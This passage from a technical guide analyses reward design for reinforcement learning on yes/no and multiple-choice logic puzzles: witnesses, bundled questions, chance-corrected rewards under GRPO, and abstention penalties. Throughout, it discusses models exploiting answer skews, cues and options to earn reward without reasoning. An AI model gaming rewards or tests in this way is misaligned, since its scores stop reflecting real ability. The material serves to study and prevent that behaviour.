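*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) challenges balancing more directly. Its subtitle, "Robust Generalization Through Shortcut Saturation", implies that an imbalance in the training data can sometimes help a model generalise. The tasks are tiny. The model gets five whole numbers below 20 and must say, for instance, whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to look at the first number or the largest one, and the experiments vary how often this gives the right answer, from 50% to 90% of training examples on the odd/even tasks. This setup, with five numbers and one planted shortcut,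 is much simpler than a puzzle generator with cues that nobody has listed. A developer who wants to leave a skew in place because of this result should also train on a balanced version and compare the two on balanced puzzles.

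## Asking for answers that are harder to guess

Balancing changes which puzzles a model sees, but not the question. An author who can also change the question can ask for an answer with so many possible values that a guess is rarely correct. This often requires changing only the wording of the question and the verifier, not the generator.

### Witnesses instead of verdicts

A witness is an object that proves a verdict and that a program can check. For a satisfiable formula it is a satisfying assignment, and for a path question it is the list of nodes on the path. The verifier tests every clause or looks up every edge, so it needs no stored answer and accepts any valid solution.

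On ten-node graphs with $p = 0.5$, always answering that there is a cycle is correct more than 99.99% of the time. If the puzzle instead asks the solver to name a cycle, guessing three random nodes is correct only when all three edges between them are present, which happens one time in eight.

Witnesses can still be easy to guess. On the same graphs, a guesser asked for a path can give the two endpoints as the whole path, which is correct half the time because half of all pairs share an edge. If the puzzles use only pairs without an edge, the guesser can put a random node between the endpoints and be right about a quarter of the time. Sparser graphs and longer shortest paths make both guesses less likely to be right.

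Answers to small 3-SAT formulas are also easy to guess. A random assignment satisfies a formula with $m$ clauses with probability $(7/8)^m$, which is 10% for 17 clauses. A better strategy is to set each variable to true if it appears more often without a negation than with one, and to false otherwise. By a rough calculation, this solves about half of random formulas with 8 variables and 17 clauses, even though each has 256 possible assignments.

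*SATURN* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning task that asks for a satisfying assignment as a string of zeros and ones. Its sample puzzle has five variables, and the first four clauses all contain "not A", so any string that makes A false satisfies all four. Adding a clause can only remove solutions, so it never makes a random guess more likely to be right. The paper makes the broader claim that adding a clause never makes a formula easier, which is doubtful because an extra clause can also give the solver a hint. If the task asked only whether the formula is satisfiable, adding clauses would eventually make "unsatisfiable" the safe guess.

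In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to find satisfying assignments for formulas with three to eight variables. Its accuracy also rose on larger formulas, but barely improved when the same kind of problem was written as a story or in the file format that SAT solvers use. The experiment shows that a model can learn from witness rewards, but not that they work better than verdict rewards, because it didn't include a model trained on verdicts.

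### When the answer is no

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but there is no equally simple proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. If the verifier requires an assignment for "yes" but accepts "no" without proof, a model can earn reward on every unsolvable puzzle just by answering "no". The puzzle author can keep unsolvable puzzles rare, as with the "infeasible" grids, or require a proof that no solution exists.

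Some graph questions have short proofs whether the answer is yes or no. The model can prove that no path exists by listing every node reachable from the start. The verifier checks that the list includes the start and excludes the destination, and that no edge leads from a listed node to an unlisted one. The model can prove that a graph has no cycle by giving an order for removing the nodes in which each node has at most one edge left when it is removed.

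These proofs also need a guessing baseline. On ten-node graphs with $p = 0.1$, the start node has no edges in about half of the puzzles without a path. In those puzzles, "only the start" is a complete proof. Requiring both endpoints to have at least one edge blocks this guess.

Satisfiability is harder because a proof that a large random formula is unsatisfiable can be exponentially long in resolution, a standard proof method that derives new clauses step by step. Zhao and colleagues ask instead for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of clauses that can't all be true together but can be if any one is removed. The model only has to mark the clauses in the subset, and the verifier runs a solver to confirm the answer. The subset has to be minimal because otherwise a model could mark every clause and always be right.

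The models Zhao and colleagues tested did much worse on this task than on finding assignments. A policy that never succeeds learns nothing from the reward, so a developer would have to start with very small formulas.

Another option is to ask for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Every formula has one, so the model doesn't have to say whether the formula is satisfiable, which it could guess. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on this task, it also got better at finding satisfying assignments, but training on satisfying assignments didn't help with this task. The verifier should reward only assignments that satisfy the largest possible number of clauses, because a random assignment already satisfies seven eighths of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula on average.

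### Counts and full assignments

Answers can still be easy to guess when a question asks "how many?" instead of "is there?", because the counts often cluster, as they did in the self-reference task. On ten-node graphs with $p = 0.3$, the number of separate pieces is 1 in 65% of cases. With $p = 0.5$, the shortest path between two nodes has length 1 in half of the graphs and length 2 in another 45%, so always guessing 1 scores about as well as a constant guess on a balanced yes/no question.

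Asking for a count also discards information that the solver had to work out. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle with eight people, guessing everyone's role at random is right 0.4% of the time. If the puzzle asks only for the number of knights, and each person's role was assigned independently with equal odds, answering "four" is right 27% of the time. It is usually better to ask for the full assignment, provided the verifier doesn't give partial credit.

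### Several questions marked together

An author who has to keep yes/no questions can put several in one puzzle and reward only a fully correct set of answers. With five balanced, independent questions, the guessing baseline falls from 1/2 to

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3.1\%$$

The drawback is that reward becomes rarer for solvers as well as guessers. The table assumes that a model solves each question with probability $s$ and otherwise guesses with a 50% chance of being right, and that GRPO samples 16 independent rollouts per puzzle.

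| Solve rate per question | One question correct | All five correct | Groups with no correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3.1% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 7.8% | 27% |
| 40% | 70% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 90% | 59% | below 0.1% |

A model with a 40% solve rate gets 1.4 times as much reward as a coin flipper on a single question, and more than five times as much on the bundle. But when the model is weak, many groups contain no correct rollout and so provide no training signal. A developer might therefore start with two questions per puzzle and add more as accuracy rises.

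Bundling questions doesn't fix a skewed generator. If 80% of the answers are yes and the questions are independent, answering yes to all five questions in a bundle still succeeds 33% of the time. Questions about the same object are rarely independent. Five path questions about one ten-node graph with $p = 0.3$ all have the answer yes at least 65% of the time, because the whole graph is connected that often.

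Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, bundled questions to make a visual test harder to guess. By their calculation, this lowered the average chance score from 22.47% to 2.89%. For several five-option tasks, they asked a separate yes/no question about each option and gave credit only if all five answers were correct. They put the chance of guessing all five at 3.13%. But when exactly one option is correct, four of the five answers are no, so a guesser who answers yes one time in five gets the whole set right with probability $0.2 \times 0.8^4$, or 8.2%. If all five questions were in one prompt, the guesser could pick one option to call correct and succeed 20% of the time.

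They also ask some questions in four ways, such as whether A matches B and whether B differs from A, and put the chance of guessing all four correctly at 6.25%. That figure is right if the model guesses each answer independently, but a model that guesses once whether the pair matches and answers consistently would succeed half the time. Rephrasing a question can expose inconsistency, but to lower a consistent guesser's chance of success, the questions need answers that don't determine one another.

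### Better wrong options

Multiple choice is the best-studied case of changing the answer format, though the main experiments use exam-style questions rather than generated puzzles. Guo and colleagues, whose two-option experiments showed how much an implausible wrong answer hurts training, measured how tempting each option was by sampling eight answers from a model. An option's strength is the share of the model's wrong answers that went to it. They then trained models on two-option questions with the weakest, a random or the strongest wrong option, and tested them on 1,413 ten-option questions:

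| Wrong option in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the results show that weak options hurt performance, but not that the strongest option is better than a random one. With weak options, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout, and their responses became shorter.

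The number of options matters partly because models adapt to the number they are trained on. Llama scored 80.3% on two-option questions after training with two options and 77.0% after training with ten. On ten-option questions, training with ten options gave the higher score. Models trained with two options chose A and B too often on those questions. Training on a mix of questions with two, four, six, eight and ten options avoided most of the loss. Averaged over all five test formats, Llama scored 66.0% after training on the mix and 66.1% after training with the best single number of options.

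Extra options also made the reward more accurate. In a sample of responses that a language model judged and people then checked, 24.1% had a correct answer but flawed reasoning when there were two options, compared with 9.5% when there were ten.

Guo and colleagues then built a program that replaces weak wrong options with generated ones that the model chooses more often. Compared with the untrained models, training on the new options raised the average score across five medical benchmarks from 39.4% to 42.6% for Qwen and from 48.6% to 51.9% for Llama. These scores are 1.7 and 2.5 points higher than those from training on the original options. Guo and colleagues repeated the runs to confirm the comparison, but the scores they list for ordinary training nearly match those of the untrained models on every benchmark, which suggests a labelling error.

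*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options, and found that harder wrong options do not reliably stop models from exploiting the options. The study tested models rather than training them, but its result is a reason to check generated options for cues to the answer.

Wrong options that are near misses can easily give away the correct answer to a logic puzzle. Suppose the correct answer to a three-person puzzle is knight, knave, knight, and each of the three wrong options changes a different person's role. Three of the four options then give the correct role for any one person, so a guesser can find the answer without reading the puzzle by taking the majority role for each person. Deriving some wrong options from other wrong options would make this strategy less reliable.

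### Removing the options

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for removing the answer options. When they made an open-ended test of factual knowledge multiple choice by adding five wrong answers to each question, the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 3% to 34%. Guessing at random on the questions it couldn't answer would have raised its score to only about 19%, so the options provided information.

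Deleting the options isn't always possible, because a question such as "Which of the following statements are true?" makes no sense without them. The ReVeL system therefore sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. It asks for a number, a keyword with accepted synonyms, a short free answer, or a True/False judgement on each original option. A program can check all of these except the free answers, which a language model has to judge. After this conversion, a program could check between 70% and 96% of the questions in four benchmarks.

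They trained two vision-language models with GRPO, either on multiple-choice questions or on rewritten ones, and tested both formats. These are the averages over the four benchmarks:

| Training | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, open | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

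Training on multiple-choice questions raised scores on multiple-choice questions but lowered them on open-ended ones, while training on the rewritten, open-ended questions raised both. This is fairly strong evidence that the format of the training questions matters. It is weaker evidence that open-ended questions teach better reasoning, because the system that rewrote the training questions also wrote the open-ended test questions, and the model may have partly learned their format.

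The True/False lists show how that could happen. The answer in the printed example is "True, False, False, False, False". If the original question had one correct option, the list has exactly one True, and a model that learns this can guess the answer as easily as before. About half of the open questions in the EMMA benchmark are of this type, and the smaller model improved from 5.7% to 18.6% on EMMA. With four or five entries per list, marking one at random as True would score about 10% to 13% on the whole benchmark. But the model also gained 4.1 to 5.3 points on the other three benchmarks, where such lists are much less common, so the format can't easily explain the whole improvement.

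### Filtering out guessable questions

Some developers discard guessable questions. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) removed all multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions from a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Their filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice, 949 true/false and 5,375 yes/no questions, with some overlap. They then used a language model to rewrite multiple-choice questions as open ones and kept 47,010 of the rewritten questions.

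Many of their other checks rely on open answers. For most sources, they kept a problem only if one of two models produced the stored answer at least once in up to 64 attempts. They took a match as a sign that the stored answer might be correct. This test would be useless on a yes/no question, because random guessing would almost certainly produce the stored answer at least once, even if that answer was wrong.

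The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a filter based on guessing itself for its 2025 model Kimi k1.5. A model tries to guess each answer without reasoning, and the developers drop the question if it succeeds within a set number of tries. This makes sense for open answers, where a correct guess is a warning sign. With few possible answers, success within several tries says little, for the same reason that pass@k does. These are the shares of questions that uniform guessing would remove in eight tries:

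| Answer format | Possible answers | Removed by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 2 | 99.6% |
| Four options | 4 | 90% |
| Three-person knights and knaves | 8 | 66% |
| Five yes/no questions together | 32 | 22% |
| Eight-person knights and knaves | 256 | 3% |

Only about four of 1,000 balanced yes/no puzzles would pass the filter. It would discard hard and easy puzzles alike and keep those on which the guesser was unlucky.

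The problem is worse when the model's guesses are biased. Suppose the model answers yes 90% of the time when it can't reason. Almost every puzzle whose answer is yes disappears, but 43% of those whose answer is no survive, because the model says yes all eight times. So a balanced generator yields a training set in which nearly every answer is no, and a policy can score almost perfectly on it by always answering no.

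For yes/no puzzles, it is safer to apply the test to the generator as a whole. The developer can compare the model's accuracy without reasoning to the accuracy of always giving the same answer, over a few thousand puzzles. If the model does much better, the developer can change the generator instead of discarding individual puzzles.

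## Rewards corrected for chance

A developer who can't change the generator or the question can still change how answers are rewarded. Four corrections are simple enough to try, but two of them have no effect on training under GRPO because its normalisation undoes them.

### Four corrections

The rescaled reward applies the chance-corrected score to each answer:

$$r' = \frac{r-g}{1-g}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, and $g$ is the guessing baseline. A correct answer still gets a reward of 1, but a wrong one now gets $-g/(1-g)$, so the best guesser averages 0. If 80% of the answers are yes, a wrong answer gets $-4$.

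The examination rule, once common in multiple-choice tests, deducts the same $g/(1-g)$ for a wrong answer but gives 0 for a blank. With five equally likely options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. Someone who is right with probability $p$ gains on average by answering if $p > g$. A guesser at the baseline therefore averages 0, the same as for leaving the question blank.

The rarity-weighted reward pays more for rarer answers. If there are $k$ possible answers and $a$ is correct for a share $P(a)$ of the puzzles, a correct $a$ earns

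$$\frac{1}{k\,P(a)}$$

When 80% of the answers are yes, a correct yes earns 0.625 and a correct no earns 2.5. Always guessing the same answer $a$ averages $P(a)/(kP(a)) = 1/k$, where $k$ is the number of possible answers, and a perfect solver averages 1. If a model flips a coin when it can't solve a puzzle, and solves yes and no puzzles at the same rate, trying to solve them earns more than a constant guess at any solve rate above zero. Without the correction, the solve rate would have to be above 60%.

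The pair reward is 1 only if the model gets both puzzles in a matched pair right. It turns the Accurate Differentiation Rate into a reward.

These are the average rewards when 80% of the answers are yes, except for the pair reward, whose puzzles are balanced by construction.

| Reward | Always yes | Always no | Coin flip | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rescaled, or examination rule with no blanks | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 1 |
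| Rarity-weighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pair | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

### Why GRPO cancels two of them

All the rollouts in a GRPO group answer the same puzzle. Let $h_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose its reward is

$$R_i = u + v\,h_i, \qquad v > 0$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the same for the whole group. This covers every reward that depends only on whether the answer is right, and *F-GRPO* (2026) writes the general case in an equivalent form. If $\bar h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $h_i$, the rewards have mean $u + v\bar h$ and standard deviation $v\sigma_h$. The advantage is then

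$$A_i = \frac{(u + v h_i) - (u + v\bar h)}{v\,\sigma_h} = \frac{h_i - \bar h}{\sigma_h}$$

Neither $u$ nor $v$ appears in the result. The rescaled reward has $u = -g/(1-g)$ and $v = 1/(1-g)$. The rarity-weighted reward has $u = 0$ and $v = 1/(kP(a^{\star}))$, where $a^{\star}$ is the correct answer. This $v$ differs from puzzle to puzzle, but all correct rollouts in a group receive the same reward because they give the same answer. So both corrections give exactly the same advantages as the plain reward.

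The ransom-note group from the first section had rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, and the correct answer was False. If False were correct for 20% of the puzzles, the rescaled rewards would be 1, −4, 1, −4, and the rarity-weighted rewards would be 2.5, 0, 2.5, 0. All three sets give advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1.

Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the cancellation slightly inexact. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes this for a similar invariance. With 16 rollouts and a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in the 80% example change by less than 0.1%. A format reward has a larger effect if only some rollouts in the group earn it, because the correction then changes how much a right answer counts relative to good formatting.

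The correction changes the logged reward but not how fast the policy would learn to answer yes. Under the rescaled reward, a policy that always answers yes would average 0 instead of 0.8, which helps anyone reading the training curve.

### Where a correction survives

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, write the advantage that remains as

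$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

The offset $u$ still cancels, but the scale $v$ remains. For a policy that answers yes with probability $q$ whatever the puzzle, on a generator with a share $c$ of yes answers, the average push under the rarity-weighted reward is

$$c\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{2c} \;-\; (1-c)\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{2(1-c)} = 0$$

The pull towards the common answer is gone, just as on a balanced generator.

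Rescaling rewards with a single baseline for all the puzzles only multiplies every advantage by the same number, like a higher learning rate. Using a separate baseline for each type of puzzle gives the most guessable types the most weight. It multiplies advantages by 5 at a baseline of 80%, by 2 for balanced yes/no puzzles and by about 1 for eight-person knights and knaves.

The rationale for rescaling is that it equalizes the reward for solving instead of guessing. On average a solution earns 1 and a guess earns $g$, so the difference is $1-g$, and rescaling raises it to 1 for every puzzle type. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the matching formula for a verifier that accepts some wrong answers at a constant rate. Subtracting the group mean removes that rate and leaves a weaker signal. They note that accepting a correct answer reached through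 flawed steps is also such an error if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. Rescaling strengthens the noise from lucky and unlucky guesses along with the signal, so it can't make a guessable puzzle as informative as an open one.

REINFORCE++, the algorithm behind Logic-RL, subtracts the average reward of the whole batch of puzzles from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Rarity weights keep their relative sizes because the same divisor applies to every puzzle. Differences in offset between puzzles also remain. Suppose half the batch is yes/no puzzles with a baseline of 80%, which the model answers by coin flip for an average rescaled reward of −1.5. The other half is eight-person puzzles, which it always gets wrong for a reward of almost 0. The batch average is about −0.75, so every wrong answer to an eight-person puzzle gets a positive advantage. Over many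 samples the effects of these advantages cancel, because they raise each response in proportion to how often it appears, but until then they add noise that subtracting a group mean would have removed.

A developer who wants to keep standard GRPO can multiply the advantages by the rarity weight after the normalisation:

$$A_i' = \frac{1}{k\,P(a^{\star})}\,A_i$$

This also brings the average push to zero for a policy that ignores the puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov mention a 2026 method that adds an abstention bonus at the same point in the calculation, to keep it out of the group's mean and standard deviation. SignBalance also rescales the advantages within a group, but according to how many rollouts were correct rather than how rare the answer is.

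Balancing the answers in the generator has the same average effect as weighting. By a standard rule of thumb for weighted samples, 64 puzzles weighted for an 80% skew are equivalent to about 41 balanced ones, and at a 95% skew to about 12. Since extra puzzles are easy to generate, balancing is usually the better choice.

| Correction | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Normalisation over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
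| Rescaled, one baseline | No effect | Larger steps | No effect |
| Rescaled, a baseline for each puzzle type | No effect | More weight on guessable types | More weight on guessable types, plus noise |
| Rarity-weighted | No effect | Removes the pull | Removes the pull |
| Examination rule, with abstentions | Changes training | Changes training | Changes training |
| Pair | Changes training | Changes training | Changes training |

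### How the pair reward acts on a guesser

To use the pair reward with GRPO, the developer can sample a group of rollouts for each of the two puzzles and match them one to one. Both rollouts in a match earn 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. On the puzzle whose answer is yes, a rollout that says yes is paid only if its partner says no, which happens with probability $1-q$ if the policy ignores the puzzles. On the other puzzle, a rollout that says no is paid with probability $q$. Without the division by the standard deviation, the two pushes add up to

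$$q(1-q)\,(1-q) - q(1-q)\,q = q(1-q)(1-2q)$$

This is negative when $q$ is above one half and positive when it is below, so the pair reward pushes a guesser back towards choosing each answer equally often, while ordinary rewards on balanced data let $q$ drift. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the direction, because the two groups have identical rewards.

One-to-one matching is noisy, since a correct rollout earns nothing if its partner happens to fail. Multiplying each rollout's reward by the success rate of the whole partner group would reduce the noise, but GRPO would cancel that rate unless it was zero, because it is the same for every rollout in the group.

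The two puzzles also have to stay in separate prompts. A model that sees both and has learned that their answers differ can guess which one is yes and get both right half the time, instead of a quarter of the time.

### Paying for "I don't know"

The examination rule still has an effect because abstaining is a third outcome, and no choice of $u$ and $v$ can turn two reward levels into three. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group of two responses, one that abstains and one that gives a wrong answer. If everything except a correct answer earns −1, both advantages are zero, but if abstaining earns 0 instead, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

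Models were trained with GRPO to answer factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When Llama-3.1-8B could consult retrieved documents on the CRAG benchmark, this training reduced its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%. Training with a two-level reward left 39.5% wrong. The three-level reward produced fewer correct answers than the two-level reward (56.6% against 60.3%), but avoided about five wrong answers for each correct one it lost.

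A blind guess at a factual question is almost never right, so a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing a clear loss. The examination rule sets the same penalty for a balanced yes/no puzzle, where a coin flip would average 0, as would abstaining. The developer would need a larger penalty to discourage guessing on these puzzles.

GRPO also gives the developer less control over the effect of the penalty, $\lambda$. In a group with only two of the three outcomes, such as wrong answers and abstentions, the earlier proof applies and $\lambda$ cancels. The size of $\lambda$ matters only in groups that contain all three.

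This causes trouble once abstaining becomes common. If one rollout out of 16 answers and the rest abstain, its advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. GRPO therefore reinforces answering whenever it is right more than half the time. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study that derives this limit. When the correct answer is yes 80% of the time, a penalty of 4 is meant to make answering yes no better than abstaining, but GRPO rewards it under these conditions. On a three-person knights-and-knaves puzzle, where the examination rule deducts only one seventh of a point for a wrong answer, GRPO would instead discourage answering by a model that is right 40% of the time. Dr. GRPO keeps the intended accuracy threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

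### Abstention on knights and knaves

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this kind of reward on logic puzzles. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO on 80,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with five to seven people, two thirds of them easy and one third hard. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points, and "I don't know" earned nothing. The researchers varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 20.

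| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Almost never abstains, about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50%, 67% or 83% | Abstains on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | Under 1% wrong, abstains on nearly all hard puzzles |
| 20 | 95% | Abstains on everything |

The paper reports that fewer than 2% of answers were wrong for all penalties from 1 to 5. The validation results for a penalty of 1 suggest slightly more, since 77.5% correct answers and 19.5% abstentions leave 3%. Either way, the model learned a good deal about where it fails. Compared with the model trained without a penalty, it lost about 6 percentage points of correct answers but avoided roughly twice that many wrong ones.

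This is strong evidence that a penalty combined with abstention can work on logic puzzles, but the experiment didn't test correction for chance. With five to seven people, a uniform guess is right between 3.1% and 0.8% of the time, so the examination rule would deduct at most about 0.03 for a wrong answer. Even the smallest penalty in the experiment was about 30 times that. Most of the wrong answers that disappeared were probably failed derivations, since a blind guess would so rarely have been right. On a yes/no generator, the model would also have to learn that a guess which is right 80% of the time isn't good enough.

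### When the policy stops answering

The collapse at a penalty of 20 has a simple explanation. A model that is right with probability $p$ when it answers earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average, which is below zero if

$$\lambda > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on school maths problems with a model that started at 70% accuracy, for which the break-even penalty is 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the trained models abstained on 1–3% of test problems. At four times the penalty, they abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. At 1.25 times the penalty, the model kept answering 94% of the problems, because within 40 steps its accuracy rose above the level needed to break even. A similar rise in accuracy may explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' run with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles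 around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300.

By this calculation, the examination rule is fairly safe, because its penalty of $g/(1-g)$ is below the break-even point for any model that does better than the guesser.

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same two outcomes under standard GRPO. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value in between for expressing uncertainty. GRPO cancels shifts and changes of scale in the reward, so this scheme is equivalent to the examination rule, and setting the uncertainty reward to 0.5 makes it equivalent to TruthRL's reward. Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 19% on five maths benchmarks before training, ended up expressing uncertainty in 100% of its training responses when the uncertainty reward was 0.5 or more. Qwen3-8B, which averaged 75%, hardly ever expressed uncertainty. A single fixed reward can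 therefore be too high for a weak model and too low to affect a strong one.

Their remedy normalises the correct and wrong rollouts only against each other. A rollout that abstains gets a fraction of a correct rollout's advantage that grows with the share of wrong answers and shrinks with the share of abstentions. Llama's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 19.1% to 28.5%, without a collapse. But the method doesn't penalise lucky answers. In a group of eight with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct rollout gets about +2.24, even if it was a guess, and each abstention gets about +1.10.

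The test most like a guessable puzzle is GPQA-Diamond, which has science questions with four options each. After the new training, Llama was right on 36% of the questions it answered, compared with 27% after plain GRPO, which is close to chance. If the paper's F1 score has its usual definition, Llama answered only about 31% of the 198 questions after the new training. The standard error of the 36% figure is then roughly 6 points, so it is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognize when it was guessing.

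### Extra reward for the rare answer

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried a version of rarity weighting in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*. They trained a model to judge whether each sentence of an answer is factually correct, using data in which 86.86% of sentences were labelled correct.

After supervised training, they continued with GRPO and compared several rewards. Rewarding correct labels alone made the model worse at flagging incorrect sentences and at picking out the worst of several answers. Only adding an extra reward for catching an incorrect sentence and an extra penalty for missing one improved both measures. The F1 score for incorrect sentences rose only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.345. Flagging every sentence would score about 0.23 if the test data had the same mix of labels.

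The extra reward for the rare label still has an effect under GRPO here because each rollout's reward has several parts. The model labels every sentence of an answer and also earns credit for judging whether each sentence matches the source documents. A larger reward for the rare label changes the relative weight of these parts within a group. On a puzzle with one yes/no answer, GRPO's normalization would cancel the same bonus.

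Rewarding the rare answer too much creates the opposite bias. If 20% of the answers are "no" but the developer estimates 10%, a correct "no" earns 5 and a correct "yes" earns about 0.56. Always answering "no" then earns an average of 1.0, while always answering "yes" earns 0.44. The developer also needs to update the weights whenever a change in difficulty shifts the answer distribution.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw the effect of rewarding one answer too highly, though they weren't correcting for skew. They trained two models to judge whether programs were correct or buggy, on data split evenly between the two. When the reward for a confirmed bug was about four times the reward for the verdict "correct", the models found 93% and 87% of the bugs. But the share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. When the ratio was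 just under three, that share hardly changed from before training. In their logic task, even the highest reward barely affected the other verdict, because the model still received more for giving that verdict correctly than for giving the unsupported one.

### Giving less weight to questions the model can't solve

Schumann and Riezler correct the advantage according to how the model is doing on each question. They start from a uniform guesser, who is right $1/k$ of the time, and estimate the probability that the model's true success rate on the question is higher. With $n$ correct answers in $G$ attempts, and no prior preference for any success rate, this is

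$$p_{\text{solvable}} = \int_{1/k}^{1} \text{Beta}(\mu;\, 1+n,\, 1+G-n)\, d\mu$$

They multiply the Dr. GRPO advantage by this number, so the factor can't cancel. On a five-option question with 32 attempts, the factor is 0.6% for one correct answer, 50% for six and 95% for ten. A single lucky answer, which GRPO would weight most heavily, therefore has almost no influence.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice maths questions, with three runs for each method, and had a language model judge the reasoning behind correct answers. On the three test sets, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning was 1.3, 3.7 and 2.3 points higher than with Dr. GRPO alone, while accuracy rose by less than a point on each. Each reasoning score is based on only 200 questions, but the difference was significant when the researchers pooled the tests. The experiment is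 good evidence that a model learns unreliable reasoning from questions it answers correctly about as often as chance.

On yes/no puzzles, however, the method could make a bias worse. Suppose a policy answers yes 90% of the time whatever the puzzle. With 32 rollouts, it gets about 29 right on a yes puzzle and three right on a no puzzle. The formula treats the first as almost certainly solvable and the second as almost certainly not, so training keeps the yes puzzles and gives almost no weight to the no puzzles, which would have corrected the policy. This happens even if the generator is balanced. Replacing $1/k$ with the frequency of the common answer wouldn't help, because the no puzzles would still look unsolvable. The method suits multiple-choice questions with shuffled options better, since a model can't be consistently right by preferring the same letter.

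### Resampling the end of a rollout

Another way to find lucky answers is to check whether the model reaches the same answer again from the same reasoning. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) keep the first 90% of each rollout's reasoning, sample eight new endings, and replace the original reward with the average reward of those endings. For short, correct rollouts on hard maths problems, only 74% of the new endings were correct on average, so many of the original answers evidently depended on luck in the last tenth of the reasoning.

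After training on the averaged rewards, one 30-billion-parameter model scored 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 91.5% after ordinary GRPO. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for sampling, but more sampling alone doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO with 128 rollouts per problem used far more compute and scored lower on every maths test. For each method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best test scores, which probably inflates all the results.

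None of the experiments used logic puzzles, but the effect on a yes/no puzzle can be worked out. If the model has reached no conclusion and guesses at random, about half of the endings are correct. Lucky and unlucky rollouts then both get a reward of about 0.5, while a solved one gets 1. The average reward for guessing is the same as before, but training no longer favours lucky guesses over unlucky ones. The correction doesn't work on a constant guess, because a model that always says yes when stuck will say yes in all eight endings, so all eight are right or all eight are wrong.

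A second step in the method could do harm here. If a rollout gets a positive advantage but its own answer was wrong, the program replaces it with one of its correct endings. This usually rescues good reasoning on an open maths problem, but on a yes/no puzzle the correct ending might just be a lucky guess.

Where the reasoning is cut also matters. Keeping 99% of it eliminated the gain on the 2026 AIME, because the kept text often already contained the answer. Keeping 25% or less made the model worse than before training. A logic puzzle may take only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, so the developer would have to cut before the model first states an answer.

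### What the corrections can't fix

A reward based only on the final answer still gives a lucky guess as much as a solution to the same puzzle. Corrections can only change the average reward for guessing over many puzzles or attempts. The pair reward makes lucky successes rarer, but a pair guessed correctly still receives as much as a solved one. To distinguish a lucky guess from a solution in a single rollout, the verifier needs more evidence, such as a witness or a set of resampled endings.

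Corrections for skew also depend on the right baseline, which has to include the cues. In the earlier example, where the answer is yes for 80% of the easy puzzles and 20% of the hard ones, rarity weights based on the overall split are all 1 and change nothing. With a cue $z$, the payment should be

$$\frac{1}{k\,P(a \mid z)}$$

A correct no on an easy puzzle then earns 2.5, and guessing from the difficulty averages 0.5, like any constant guess.

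Each additional cue makes the weights more extreme. In Zhang and colleagues' logic problems, the answer was True in 99.1% of the problems with one combination of cues. A correct answer of False to such a problem would need about 56 times the ordinary reward, and a single mislabelled problem could dominate a batch.

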